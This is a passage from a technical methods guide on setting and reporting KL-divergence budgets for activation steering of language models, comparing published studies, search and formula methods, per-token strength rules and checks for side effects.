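A researcher can also derive the budget from a tolerance. If no event's probability may change by more than 5 percentage points, the budget should be 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. When the budget is a mean over prompts, the inequality limits only the average change, so the change on a single prompt can be larger. The inequality is also a weak safeguard against rare but serious outcomes. The increase from 0.0001 to 0.0105 in the earlier example is only about 1 percentage point, well within the 7 points that a budget of 0.01 nats allows.

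A KL budget for each token limits changes in the next token, but small changes add up over a response. One of the worked solutions in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* is 603 tokens long. If steering used the full budget of 0.001 nats at every token, forward KL for the whole response would be about 0.6 nats. The probability of an event that depends on the whole response, such as reaching the correct answer, could then change by up to 55 percentage points. The paper's method does have a large effect on whole responses, shortening reasoning by up to two thirds.

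Above 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much a probability can change. A related bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), still does, but it quickly becomes too loose to be useful. It allows a change of 93 percentage points at 2 nats and more than 99.9 at 10.

### Budgets in published studies

The table lists five published budgets and, for comparison, a study that uses a penalty instead of a budget.

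| Study | Text | Tokens scored | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* | 50 activations from mathematics problems | Next token | Forward | At most 0.001 nats, by formula |
| *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* | 200 Wikipedia sentences | One next token | Forward | 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats |
| Kaneko and colleagues | Fixed development text from the task | Average per token | Forward | 0.01, 0.05 (main) and 0.10 nats |
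| Luo and colleagues | Neutral prompts | 16 tokens | Forward | 0.09 to 0.11 nats |
| Zhang and colleagues | The input under evaluation | One next token | Forward | Within 1% of a reference intervention's KL |
| Entesari and colleagues | Responses by the steered model | Whole response | Reverse | No fixed budget; a penalty on estimated KL |

Papers also choose the size of the budget in different ways. Kaneko and colleagues chose three values that every method in their comparison could reach, and fixed them before looking at the test results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses the KL that results from adding the mean-difference vector at a set fraction of the activation's length. The fraction is a tenth for two of its three models and a hundredth for Gemma, whose activations are far longer. A budget defined this way changes with the vector. When the study rebuilt its Llama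 sentiment vector from the steering prompts instead of longer review extracts, the budget fell from 0.0016 to 0.0008 nats.

The figure of 0.1 nats appears in two rows but may not mean the same thing in both. Kaneko and colleagues average KL over tokens, while Luo and colleagues do not specify whether they sum or average over their 16 tokens. If they average, the two studies allow about the same KL per token. If they sum, each token gets about 0.006 nats on average, a sixteenth as much, which corresponds to a quarter of the strength by the small-step formula.

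Even if both KL figures were averaged the same way, they would be measured on different text. Luo and colleagues measure only side effects on neutral prompts, while the figure from Kaneko and colleagues includes the intended change in sentiment or truthfulness. The baselines also differ. Kaneko and colleagues replace the model's activations with approximations built from a small number of active features, and steer by changing those features. Their KL compares this modified model with and without steering, so it leaves out the divergence caused by the approximation. When they replaced activations at one layer at a time, that divergence averaged 0.048 nats across eight models, almost as much as their main steering budget of 0.05 nats. During steering they replace activations at every layer, which introduces error at each one, so the steered model may diverge from the original by much more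 than 0.05 nats.

The KL reported for the same vector can vary widely with the number of tokens it is summed over. If a vector causes 0.00625 nats of KL at every token, the reported figure would be about 0.006 for a single next token, 0.1 for 16 tokens, and 3.75 for a 600-token response. A reader who saw only these numbers might conclude that the researchers had used three very different strengths.

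### What to report

Other researchers can reproduce and compare a KL budget if the study states:

- the source and number of the prompts, any chat formatting, and whether the prompts overlap with the data used to build or test the vector;
- the tokens scored, who or what wrote them, and whether the KL is a sum or an average;
- the layer and token positions at which the vector enters;
- the direction of KL, the unit (0.1 bits is only 0.07 nats) and the sampling temperature, which rescales the logits;
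- the part of the vocabulary included, and the treatment of any tokens left out;
- the model that counts as unsteered, if it is not the original;
- the target KL, the tolerance and the value actually reached, with the mean, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the maximum over prompts;
- the reason for the chosen size, and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the behavioural results;
- the number of vectors or inputs that failed to reach the target, and what happened to them in the analysis.

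## Finding the strength that meets the budget

For a given vector and a fixed set of prompts and scored tokens, the measured KL depends only on the strength c. The researcher can find the c that meets the chosen budget through trial runs, or calculate a supposedly safe c from the model's derivatives.

### The search

1. Run the unsteered model on all the prompts and save its log-probabilities at every scored position. For 200 prompts with 16 scored tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes about 1.6 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.
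2. Add the vector at a small trial strength and run the model on the same text.
3. Compute KL from the saved and the new log-probabilities, and summarise it as the budget requires.
4. Raise or lower c until one tested strength gives less KL than the budget and another gives more. These two strengths bracket the target.
5. Try a strength between them, and let it replace the end of the bracket that lies on the same side of the budget. Repeat as needed.
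6. Stop when KL is within a set tolerance of the budget.
7. Record c, and only then look at the behaviour.

KL depends only on c when every trial uses the same text. If the budget applies to responses the steered model writes, KL also varies with the random draws. Reusing random seeds reduces this variation but does not remove it.

The tolerance can be fairly loose because KL grows roughly with the square of the strength c, so a 10 per cent error in KL is only about a 5 per cent error in strength. Luo and colleagues accept 0.09 to 0.11 nats, and two directions at opposite ends of that range could differ in effect by about a tenth because of the tolerance alone. Zhang and colleagues use a tolerance of 1 per cent, which suits their purpose because they compare interventions whose effects are often nearly equal.

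Each vector needs its own search. Its negative needs one too, because KL at −c equals KL at c only when c is small. Kaneko and colleagues calibrate separately for every method, task, training seed and direction of steering.

The last step prevents the bias that comes from choosing a strength by its results. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, picks the coefficient at which each vector's effect differs most from that of ten random vectors. Picking it on the test questions would inflate the results, so the study tunes on half of its questions and then locks the coefficient, but 12 to 15 per cent of the test questions were also used in tuning. Luo and colleagues, whose search uses no behaviour scores, also record a digital fingerprint of every direction before they open the test results, so that nobody can swap a direction afterwards.

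### Interpolating in the square root of KL

Halving the bracket at each step always works if KL rises steadily with c, but it makes no use of how far each measurement was from the target. The quadratic approximation allows a better guess. If KL is proportional to c², √KL is proportional to c, so a straight line through two measurements of √KL should reach the square root of the target KL close to the correct c.

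Take an illustrative case with a budget of 0.1 nats. The first trial, at c = 2, gives a KL of 0.04. If √KL is proportional to c, the budget requires

c = 2 · √(0.1 / 0.04) = 3.16

Suppose KL at 3.16 turns out to be 0.13, because it rises faster than the square. The two trials now bracket the target, and interpolation between their square roots gives

c = 2 + (3.16 − 2) · (√0.1 − √0.04) / (√0.13 − √0.04) = 2.84

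If KL follows a power law between the two measured points, it will be 0.099 at this strength, within about 1 per cent of the budget. Interpolating in KL itself would give c = 2.77 and a KL of 0.093, and halving the bracket would give c = 2.58 and a KL of 0.077. Reaching a 1 per cent tolerance by halving alone could take seven more trials.

Interpolation can be slow where KL divergence curves strongly as steering strength changes, because every new guess can fall on the same side of the budget and leave one end of the bracket fixed. If the same end stays fixed twice in a row, a researcher can halve the bracket once and then return to interpolation.

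*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* interpolates the steering effect along √KL, instead of the strength. It steers at six strengths, from 0.02 to 0.8 times the activation's length (scaled down for Gemma), and interpolates between the two whose KL values lie on either side of the budget. This avoids a final run, but the reported effect is an estimate for an untested strength. It also requires the effect to be close to linear in √KL, which is a stronger assumption than interpolating the strength needs. Luo and colleagues fitted KL against strength in twelve cases and found that the quadratic law held, but the effect per unit of √KL was not constant. When the tested strengths are far apart, interpolating the strength and then measuring the effect there is safer.

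### A strength from a formula

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* calculates the steering strength instead of searching for it. Its method, Activation-Steered Compression, shortens the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The steering vector is the mean difference, over 50 problems, between activations for concise solutions written by GPT-4o and verbose solutions written by the model itself.

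The derivation uses two quantities. The first, a, is the length of the logit shift per unit of strength at the start, ‖Jv‖, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers and v has length one. The second, L, limits curvature: after the activation has moved a distance t along v, the Jacobian has changed by at most Lt. The logits therefore move at a rate of at most a + Lt, and over the whole push they move by at most

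ac + ½Lc²

To turn this length into KL, recall that KL is at most an eighth of the squared gap between the largest and smallest logit shifts. The squared gap between two numbers is never more than twice the sum of their squares, so KL is at most a quarter of the sum of all the squared shifts. (The paper gets the same constant from the eigenvalues of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ.) Substituting the limit on the logit shift gives

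KL ≤ ¼(ac + ½Lc²)² = ¼a²c² + ¼aLc³ + (1/16)L²c⁴

The paper drops the last term and sets the rest equal to the budget κ. With x = Lc/a, this becomes a cubic equation:

x³ + x² = 4κL²/a⁴

Its positive root gives a provisional strength c = ax/L. This is slightly too large, because the omitted term is positive, so the paper multiplies it by a safety factor of 1 − x/4. The result meets the full bound whenever x is below 4.

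With the paper's budget of 0.001 nats and illustrative values of a = 0.1 and L = 0.1, the right-hand side of the cubic is 0.4, so x and the provisional strength are both about 0.514. At that strength the full bound is 0.00104 nats, just over budget. The safety factor of 0.87 lowers the strength to 0.448 and the bound to 0.00075 nats.

The cubic is in fact unnecessary. The full bound is a perfect square, so the budget is met exactly when ac + ½Lc² = 2√κ, and this quadratic has the solution

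c = [√(a² + 4L√κ) − a] / L

In the example this gives 0.505. It needs no safety factor and allows a strength 13 per cent higher than the paper's formula does.

Either version can give a strength far below what the budget allows, because the bound ignores the tokens' probabilities. If the logit shift were spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, a strength more than 200 times larger would still meet the budget. Only the search is suitable for comparing vectors at equal KL, because it finds the strength at which the KL reaches the budget, while the formula only gives one that should keep the KL within it.

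### Does the formula guarantee the budget?

The paper describes its limit on strength as a guarantee that the output stays within the chosen divergence. The inequality holds when a and L are correct for the given activation, but the paper estimates a with a median and L with a 95th percentile, which do not cover every input. In the worked case, if a is 0.2 instead of 0.1 for some input, the bound at the chosen strength rises from 0.00075 to 0.0025 nats, two and a half times the budget.

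Two further gaps would remain even if the paper used the maximum of both quantities. First, the paper calculates curvature only at each unsteered activation, but the proof requires a limit that holds all along the push. Second, the proof covers a change to a single activation, but the method steers every new token during generation, so the later layers at each position also read from steered activations at earlier positions. The resulting shift in the logits does not appear in a. The formula therefore gives a calibrated estimate, which a researcher should check by measuring KL.

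The experiments do not provide this check. The appendix lists one strength for each model and describes the choice as "based on" the formula's limit, but it gives no values of a or L, so readers cannot recompute the limit. The formula should also give a different strength for each vector, yet the paper lists only one strength per model even though it builds separate vectors for its two sets of mathematics problems.

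| Model | Strength | Tokens on MATH500 | Tokens on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.275 | 3,984 → 1,543 (−61%) | 1,080 → 536 (−50%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 0.46 | 3,554 → 2,353 (−34%) | 2,610 → 850 (−67%) |
| QwQ-32B | 0.50 | 4,508 → 2,222 (−51%) | 1,530 → 830 (−46%) |

The derivation assumes that v has length one, but the method multiplies these strengths by the raw mean difference. The strengths are still correct if the researchers also calculated a and L with the raw vector, since the same algebra then holds with c as a multiplier. If they calculated a and L with the unit vector but steered with the raw one, the added vector was too long by a factor equal to the raw vector's length. For a raw vector of length 10, KL would be about 100 times the intended value. The paper does not specify which vector it used for the estimates.

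The method shortened reasoning well in these tests. The largest reduction was 67.43 per cent, for the LLaMA model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.4 percentage points across the six combinations. A prompt asking for very short drafts came close in some cases (550 tokens against the method's 536 for the Qwen model on GSM8K) but not in others (3,028 against 2,353 for the LLaMA model on MATH500, a harder set). The paper also reports a 2.73-fold speedup for an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH500, which is hard to reconcile with a token count that fell by a factor of only 1.5.

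The paper reports no measured KL, so this doesn't show that KL stayed below 0.001 nats. A logit shift within the formula's limit could change any token's probability by at most about 9 per cent of its value. Changes that small might add up to much shorter answers over thousands of tokens, or the real shifts might have been larger. The closest the paper comes to testing the formula is a sweep of strengths on the Qwen model, in which accuracy on MATH500 dropped markedly by a strength of 0.5. According to the paper, the formula's value lies close to the point where accuracy begins to fall. This is useful evidence for the strength but weak evidence for the formula, because the researchers also chose the budget, and a budget four times larger would have given up to twice the strength.

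### When the search fails

A bracketing search assumes that KL rises with c. This would always be true of both forward and reverse KL if the logits changed linearly with c. A fall in KL as c increases therefore indicates nonlinearity in the later layers or the final normalisation, or numerical noise. When KL falls, several strengths can meet the same budget. Suppose strengths of 1 to 5 give KL values of 0.03, 0.09, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.16. KL crosses a budget of 0.1 three times, and a search that tested only the two ends of the range could settle on any of the crossings. For steering, it makes sense to take the smallest of these strengths, which is closest to the unsteered model.

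Testing a coarse grid of strengths before narrowing the search shows such dips. Zhang and colleagues evaluate nine multiples of each intervention, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. If none gives a KL within tolerance of the target, they look for neighbouring multiples whose KLs lie on either side of it. They choose the pair closest to 1, the unscaled intervention, and halve the gap up to 12 times. They do not assume that KL always rises with strength, and they do not try a second pair if the first fails. Dips affect searches on single inputs, like theirs, more than searches on the mean KL over many prompts, because averaging partly cancels irregularities.

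Sometimes no tested strength reaches the budget. If a plot of √KL against c is still rising at the largest strength, the range is too short. Zhang and colleagues recovered 139 of 203 failed searches by doubling their range afterwards. If the curve has flattened, the output may be approaching the fixed distribution that normalisation imposes at large strengths, and a longer range will not help. Luo and colleagues found no budget common to all their directions in an early sweep of 2,196 points. In their main audit, they searched for each direction's strength separately, and all 962 directions reached the target.

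When a search fails, Zhang and colleagues keep the closest attempt but still count it as unmatched. Dropping these cases without reporting them would favour vectors that fail on the hardest inputs, and increasing c without limit to meet the budget risks comparing broken text. If many vectors fail, it is better to lower the budget for all of them.

Rounding error matters when the budget is very small. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If rounding affects two sets of logits of that size independently, the toy distribution from earlier would show a KL of about 0.0006 nats with no steering, more than half of a 0.001-nat budget. Rounding can also erase a small steering change before it reaches the later layers, so KL stays at zero as c grows and then jumps. Zhang and colleagues compute the logits in 32-bit numbers, never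 set the tolerance below 0.000001 nats, and treat targets of 0.00000001 nats or less as unmatchable. The KL between two runs of the unsteered model, with the prompts grouped into different batches, gives the noise floor. The budget should be well above it.

The fourth kind of failure appears only on prompts that were not used in the search, so it cannot be detected during the search. A strength that produces 0.1 nats on one set of prompts may produce 0.08 or 0.13 on another. Because the search fits only one number, this difference comes mainly from which prompts were sampled. If KL varies between prompts with a standard deviation of twice its mean, the standard error with 200 prompts is 14 per cent of the mean, or about 7 per cent in strength. With 20 prompts it is 45 per cent of the mean. Narrowing the search to 1 per cent does not reduce this error.

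The remedy is to measure KL again on fresh prompts of the same kind, without changing the strength c, and to report both values. Changing c in response would make the fresh prompts part of the search. Repeating the selection with groups of prompts left out is an easier but weaker check. Zhang and colleagues did this when they selected one shared strength for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 158 inputs. They got 1.25 whichever of 17 word groups they removed. However, their candidates were 0.25 apart, and moving from 1.25 to 1.5 raises KL by 44 per cent under the quadratic formula, so the check could detect only large instabilities.

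### Cost in forward passes

Most of the compute in a search goes to running the model on the prompts. The unsteered runs happen only once, and their results can be reused for every vector. Each trial strength then requires one steered run per prompt, whether the budget covers one token or 16, as long as the text is fixed. The table assumes 200 prompts and one vector.

| Method | Unsteered runs | Steered runs |
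|---|---|---|
| Search with square-root interpolation, three trials | 200 | 600 |
| Six fixed strengths, as in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* | 200 | 1,200 |
| Separate search for each input, as in Zhang and colleagues | 200 | Up to 4,000, plus the reference intervention |
| Formula from *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* | None | None, but 50 first-derivative and 50 second-derivative calculations |

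Each of the formula's derivative calculations takes several times as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is perhaps equal to a few hundred passes. The paper reports a time of a few seconds, even for large models. Checking the resulting strength on 200 prompts adds 400 runs, which removes most of the saving over a three-trial search. The formula is more useful for choosing the first trial strength, or for setting a cautious limit when a researcher cannot run a search.

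The search takes more compute when a study compares many vectors. At three trials each, the 962 directions in one of Luo and colleagues' audits would need about 740,000 steered runs on a set of 256 neutral prompts. On fixed text, the researcher can save the activations at the steered layer and rerun only the layers after it, since steering doesn't change the earlier ones. This halves the computation for a vector added halfway through the model. Methods that set the strength afresh at every token, as *Neural Procedural Memory* does, have to repeat the search throughout generation.

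## Adjusting the strength during generation

A strength that produces the right KL on average can be wrong for most individual tokens. One reason is that the model's confidence varies from token to token, which changes how much KL a given strength produces. Another is that the text generated so far makes later steering less necessary. After a few words of Italian, a model tends to continue in Italian without steering, so steering that was necessary for the first word only disturbs the later ones.

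In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) studied how to adjust steering strength during generation in Mistral 7B. They built steering vectors for the language, safety and formality of answers, and added them to the attention outputs of every layer. They first compared three schedules: steering only the first token, steering every token equally, and reducing the strength steadily to zero. In one test, they asked the model in English to name two types of desert biome while steering it towards Italian. When they steered only the first token, the model began with "Due" (Italian for "two") but continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate". A constant strength of 1 gave fluent Italian, but a constant strength of 4 gave a jumble of Italian words. The declining schedule kept most of the steering effect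 and lost less fluency, which suggests that later tokens need less steering. The best strength still depended on the property. A strength of 1 was enough for Italian, French and Spanish, but Chinese and unsafe answers needed more.

### Dynamic activation composition

Scalena and colleagues therefore designed a rule that sets the strength afresh at every token:

1. Run the unsteered model on the question and the text generated so far.
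2. Run the model on the same text with a strong trial push, at strength 2.
3. From each of the two distributions, take the most likely tokens that together reach a probability p_top, such as 0.5. Keep every token on either list and rescale both distributions to sum to one over these tokens.
4. Set c = min(KL(unsteered ‖ trial), 2), using the rescaled distributions.
5. Generate the next token at strength c.

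When steering several properties at once, the method calculates a separate KL and strength for each.

A large KL therefore raises the strength. Here, KL estimates how much steering is still needed, rather than how much damage steering does. If the text is already in Italian, trial steering changes the output little, so the strength falls towards zero.

The rule does not control the resulting KL. By the small-step formula, a trial KL of 0.5 nats gives a strength of 0.5 and an actual KL of about 0.03 nats, while a trial KL of 2 nats gives a strength of 2 and an actual KL of 2 nats. A fourfold difference in trial KL therefore produces a 64-fold difference in actual KL. Setting the strength equal to the KL in nats is also arbitrary, because measuring KL in bits would make every strength below the limit 44 per cent higher.

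Computing KL over the shortened token list can switch steering off entirely. If the same token ranks first in both distributions, with a probability of at least p_top in each, it is the only token left. Its rescaled probability is then 1 in both, so KL is zero, even if the trial push cut its original probability from 0.95 to 0.55.

Scalena and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of properties, such as unsafe answers in French. The strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. They report that the rule gave the best balance between steering and fluency in most cases, even though they had chosen the best strength for each rival schedule. To measure fluency, they generated answers by prompting a model with examples of the behaviour, then calculated the steered model's perplexity on those answers (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token). Too little steering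 also raises this perplexity, because a model that still favours English gives Italian text a low probability.

The published examples show mixed results. On one harmful question, perplexity rose by 1.31 under the dynamic rule, compared with 1.68 for the best declining schedule that produced an unsafe answer. On the desert question in Chinese, perplexity rose by 18.05 under the rule, the same as with a constant strength of 1, but by only 6.17 with a constant strength of 2. The rule probably steered too little in that case. All the experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters.

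### A ceiling on KL

*Neural Procedural Memory* steers agents that carry out tasks such as online shopping and household chores in a simulation. It builds each steering vector from successes and failures on similar past tasks, then chooses the strength from a fixed set of candidates A:

c = max{ c in A : KL(unsteered ‖ steered at c) ≤ κ }

Here a large KL lowers the strength, so that steering doesn't change any token too much. The paper describes this ceiling as a simplified version of dynamic composition, the method by Scalena and colleagues. But dynamic composition raises the strength when KL is large, because steering still makes a difference at those tokens.

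The toy vocabulary shows how much the strengths chosen under the two rules can differ. Suppose adding one unit of the vector raises the logit of token C by 1, the candidate strengths are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and the KL ceiling is 0.1 nats. The table compares the rules at three points in a text, with p_top set to 0.4 for dynamic composition.

| Unsteered probabilities of A, B, C | KL at c = 1 | KL at c = 2 | KL at c = 4 | Strength under the ceiling | Strength under dynamic composition |
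|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.294 | 1.450 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.042 | 0.389 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.95 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.150 | 2 | 0 |

A fixed strength of 2 would produce almost three times the permitted KL at the first point. A fixed strength of 1 would stay within the ceiling everywhere but use less than a fifth of the permitted KL at the other two points. Using the ceiling to set the strength at each point avoids both problems, but it also allows a strength of 2 at the third point, where C already has 95 per cent of the probability and steering is unnecessary. Dynamic composition steers only at the first point. A researcher could combine the rules by using dynamic composition to choose a strength, then reducing it wherever the KL exceeds the ceiling.

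The spacing of the candidates also affects the choice. At the first point, the ceiling permits a strength of about 1.26, but the rule selects 1, the largest candidate below that.

With steering, the average score over four agent benchmarks rose from 28.1 to 31.4 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 30.6 to 36.3 for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are weak evidence for the ceiling because the paper does not test it separately from the rest of the method. It is also unclear whether the rule runs at every token. The formula refers to a single token, but the paper describes the steering as constant, and its timings include one 130-millisecond probe and no measurable delay during generation. The method may therefore choose the strength only once, before generation starts.

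### A separate vector for every position

Entesari and colleagues optimise the vector itself, with a separate vector uₜ for each position t in the response. Their method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization, tries to increase a reward, such as a preference score or the share of software tests that a program passes. It adds the vectors just before the logits and maximises

J(u) = E[R(y)] − (λ/2) Σₜ uₜᵀF̄ₜuₜ

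R(y) is the reward for a response y written by the steered model, and F̄ₜ is the local Fisher matrix at position t, averaged over text from the unsteered model. For small vectors, the sum is therefore about λ times the KL of the whole response. The weight λ controls the size of the KL penalty but does not set an upper limit on the KL.

All the vectors start at zero. Each round of optimisation then has four steps:

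1. Sample K responses with the current vectors.
2. Score each response and subtract the average score of the others, which gives its advantage aᵢ.
3. At each position, compute gₜ = (1/K) Σᵢ aᵢWᵀ(eᵢₜ − pᵢₜ). W is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits, pᵢₜ holds the steered probabilities, and eᵢₜ has a 1 for the token the model drew and zeros elsewhere.
4. Replace uₜ with uₜ + η(gₜ − λF̄ₜuₜ), where η is the step size.

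The term gₜ pushes each vector towards tokens that appeared in better responses. The other term shrinks the vector, mostly along directions that increase KL divergence a lot. The first round is unsteered, so its responses also provide the estimate of F̄ₜ without extra sampling. After the last round, the method returns the best response from any round. The vectors depend on token position, not content, so every response to a prompt gets the same push at its fortieth token, whatever the first 39 tokens are.

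The paper reports that its method had the highest mean best-so-far reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. Best-so-far reward is the highest reward among the responses sampled for a prompt. The comparison methods were best-of-N, which samples the same number of unsteered responses and keeps the best, and AISP, which searches for steering vectors by random sampling.

| Task | Model | Best-of-N | AISP | Entesari and colleagues |
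|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score | LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Preference score | Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Preference score | Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Preference score | Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Software tests passed (%) | LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Software tests passed (%) | Gemma 3 4B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Software tests passed (%) | Llama 3 8B | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

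One of the six, programming with Llama 3 8B, is a tie with best-of-N. Most of the other gains are modest. A successful search through 256 or 1,024 responses also raises the measure, so it does not show how good a typical response from the final steered model is. On the preference task, the same reward model guided the optimisation and scored the result.

A separate comparison on 100 prompts replaced the Fisher penalty with a plain penalty on squared length:

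| Method | Reward | Total vector length | KL per response (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Plain length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – | – |

The length penalty seems to have been so heavy that its vectors hardly affected the output, so the comparison does not show which penalty leads to more reward at equal KL. KL divided by squared length is about 0.0004 for both methods. This gives no sign that the Fisher penalty led to directions that cause less KL for their length, although vectors of such different lengths are hard to compare. A fairer test would reduce the weight of the length penalty until both methods reached the same KL.

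### Limiting activations instead of outputs

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the strength without using the output, by limiting how unusual the steered activation may be. The method collects activations at the last token of prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour, and reduces them to the few directions in which they vary most. It then measures an activation's Mahalanobis distance from this group, which is its distance from the group's average relative to the group's spread in each direction. At each token, the strength is the largest c that keeps the steered activation within the distance that contains 95 per cent of the group.

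The squared distance is a quadratic function of c, so this largest strength is the larger root of a quadratic equation. If no strength reaches the permitted region, the method uses the one that comes closest. It applies this rule separately in every layer where the steering vector separates the two behaviours well enough.

In-distribution steering protects against abnormal internal states, not against large changes in output. It would permit moving an activation from the middle of the "refuse" group to the middle of the "comply" group, which could reverse the answer. A small KL ceiling would block that move. Steering that has no effect on the later layers causes no KL divergence, but it may still move the activation outside the permitted region. If the activation has already gone too far, the formula can return a negative strength, which pulls it back. One weakness is that the group comes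 from activations at the ends of prompts, while the method steers generated tokens, whose activations may differ for unrelated reasons.

Vogels and colleagues compared their method, in-distribution steering, with constant strengths of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, which sets the strength from a linear classifier's output. Across 18 combinations of model and open-ended task, in-distribution steering always ranked first or second for the share of responses it corrected. Its average rank for perplexity was third of four, so its advantage was in correcting responses, not in fluency.

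MERA broke down when steering towards or away from refusal, with a perplexity of 18.1 on a small Gemma model, against 7.9 for in-distribution steering. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to MERA's higher average strength (0.28 against 0.12), which they argue accumulates over many tokens. But in-distribution steering averaged 0.33 on another task without breaking down, so average strength cannot fully explain the breakdown.

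### Extra runs and cached context

Comparing outputs at every token multiplies the compute needed for generation. The table lists the number of model runs each rule requires if applied at every token.

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Constant strength | 1 per token |
| In-distribution steering | 1 per token, plus a small calculation in each steered layer |
| Dynamic composition, one property | 3 per token (unsteered, trial and final) |
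| KL ceiling, four candidates | 5 per token (unsteered and four candidates) |
| Entesari and colleagues | 256 or 1,024 whole responses per prompt |

A researcher can run the candidate values for the KL ceiling in parallel, which saves time but not computation. Entesari and colleagues found that, on the smallest model, their method took 49 seconds per prompt and used 10.7 gigabytes of memory at its peak, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 gigabytes for best-of-N.

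Memory is also a concern for the other methods because language models cache intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid processing the whole text again at every token. If the earlier tokens were steered, their cached results contain the effects of steering. A researcher can therefore compare the steered output with either of two unsteered outputs. One comes from a clean run with no steering at any token, and this comparison measures the effect of all steering so far on the current token. The other comes from switching off steering at the current token while keeping the steered cache, and this comparison measures only the effect of steering at that token.

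A KL ceiling computed from the steered cache reflects only the current push, so it can miss much of the divergence from the unsteered model. If earlier steering and the current push shift the logits equally and in the same direction, the total shift is twice the current one and the total KL is about four times as large, so the ceiling would miss about three quarters of it. Scalena and colleagues' formula uses the unsteered model on the full text, which implies a separate run without steering. That run needs a second cache, but only for the layers after the first steered one. Vectors added just before the logits avoid the problem because they never enter the cache.

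### Small shifts over a long text

Small changes also add up over a response under a per-token ceiling, and a rule that always takes the largest permitted strength tends to use much of its allowance at every token. Suppose the unsteered model would never switch to Italian. A forward KL ceiling of 0.1 nats limits the probability of switching at any one token to 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. If steering reaches that limit at every token, the probability of having switched is 63 per cent after 10 tokens and 95 per cent after 30. The ceiling delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, and it gives the researcher little control over when it happens.

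A researcher who wants to limit the whole response can instead add up the reverse KL at each token as the steered model writes, and stop steering before the total exceeds a limit such as 5 nats. The reverse KL of the whole response then cannot exceed that limit, however long the response is. This method also allows a large change at the first few tokens, where Scalena and colleagues found that steering matters most. The limit holds only if the comparison uses a clean run and the model switches to the clean cache when steering stops. Otherwise the steered activations stored in the old cache would still affect later tokens.

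## Checking for damage that the budget misses

Meeting a KL budget on neutral text limits only the average change in next-token probabilities on similar text. Steering within that budget may still cause large shifts on a few prompts, affect other kinds of prompts differently, produce a faulty version of the intended behaviour, or let small errors build up over a long output.

Even on the neutral text, the output can change visibly when the KL is low. If two tokens with probabilities of 0.26 and 0.25 swap places, the KL is only 0.0004 nats. But a model that always picks the most likely token will write a different word, and everything after it may differ too. For this reason, Park and colleagues track changes in the ranking of tokens alongside KL.

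### Rare failures

Upper quantiles and the maximum reveal a rare failure only if the sample includes a prompt that triggers it. If steering badly damages a fraction r of prompts, a random sample of n prompts contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance of including one requires about 3/r prompts. A sample of 200 is therefore enough for a failure that affects 1.5 per cent of prompts, but it has only an 18 per cent chance of including one that affects one prompt in 1,000. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts.

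A larger sample requires only more compute. Running each of 3,000 prompts once with steering and once without takes 6,000 runs, compared with 800 for the three-trial search described earlier, but the researcher needs to do this only for the final strength. It then makes sense to read the outputs with the highest KL instead of a random selection, though some of them will be harmless rewordings.

### Prompts unlike the neutral set

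Siu, Crispino and colleagues (*SteeringControl*, 2025) tested five steering methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They steered the models towards answering harmful requests, hallucinating less and showing less bias, then measured ten behaviours they had not tried to change. In the standard version of each method, they discarded any candidate direction that produced too much KL on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The paper gives the limit as "10%", presumably meaning 0.1 nats.

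Directions that passed this filter still changed other behaviours. The shifts were fairly small on reasoning questions and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), the checks that earlier studies of refusal steering usually ran. Sycophancy and anthropomorphism (the model describing itself in human terms) shifted more. This is plausible because a request for a recipe gives a model little opportunity to flatter the user or claim to have feelings. However, each of these social behaviours had only 110 test prompts. For a behaviour that appears in half the answers, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so small shifts could be noise.

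The KL filter did prevent some damage. When Siu and colleagues removed it, the target effect often improved slightly, but the unsteered behaviours shifted more. This suggests that KL on ordinary instructions is somewhat related to harm elsewhere. But comparing results with and without the filter can't show how much harm each additional 0.01 nats causes, and the size of the trade-off differed between models and behaviours.

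They also tried conditional steering, which switches on only when the activations are similar enough to a chosen condition vector. This version had no KL filter, yet it accounted for most of the best trade-offs between target effect and side effects. They would have learned little from a KL filter on neutral text, as with the conditional rotation described earlier.

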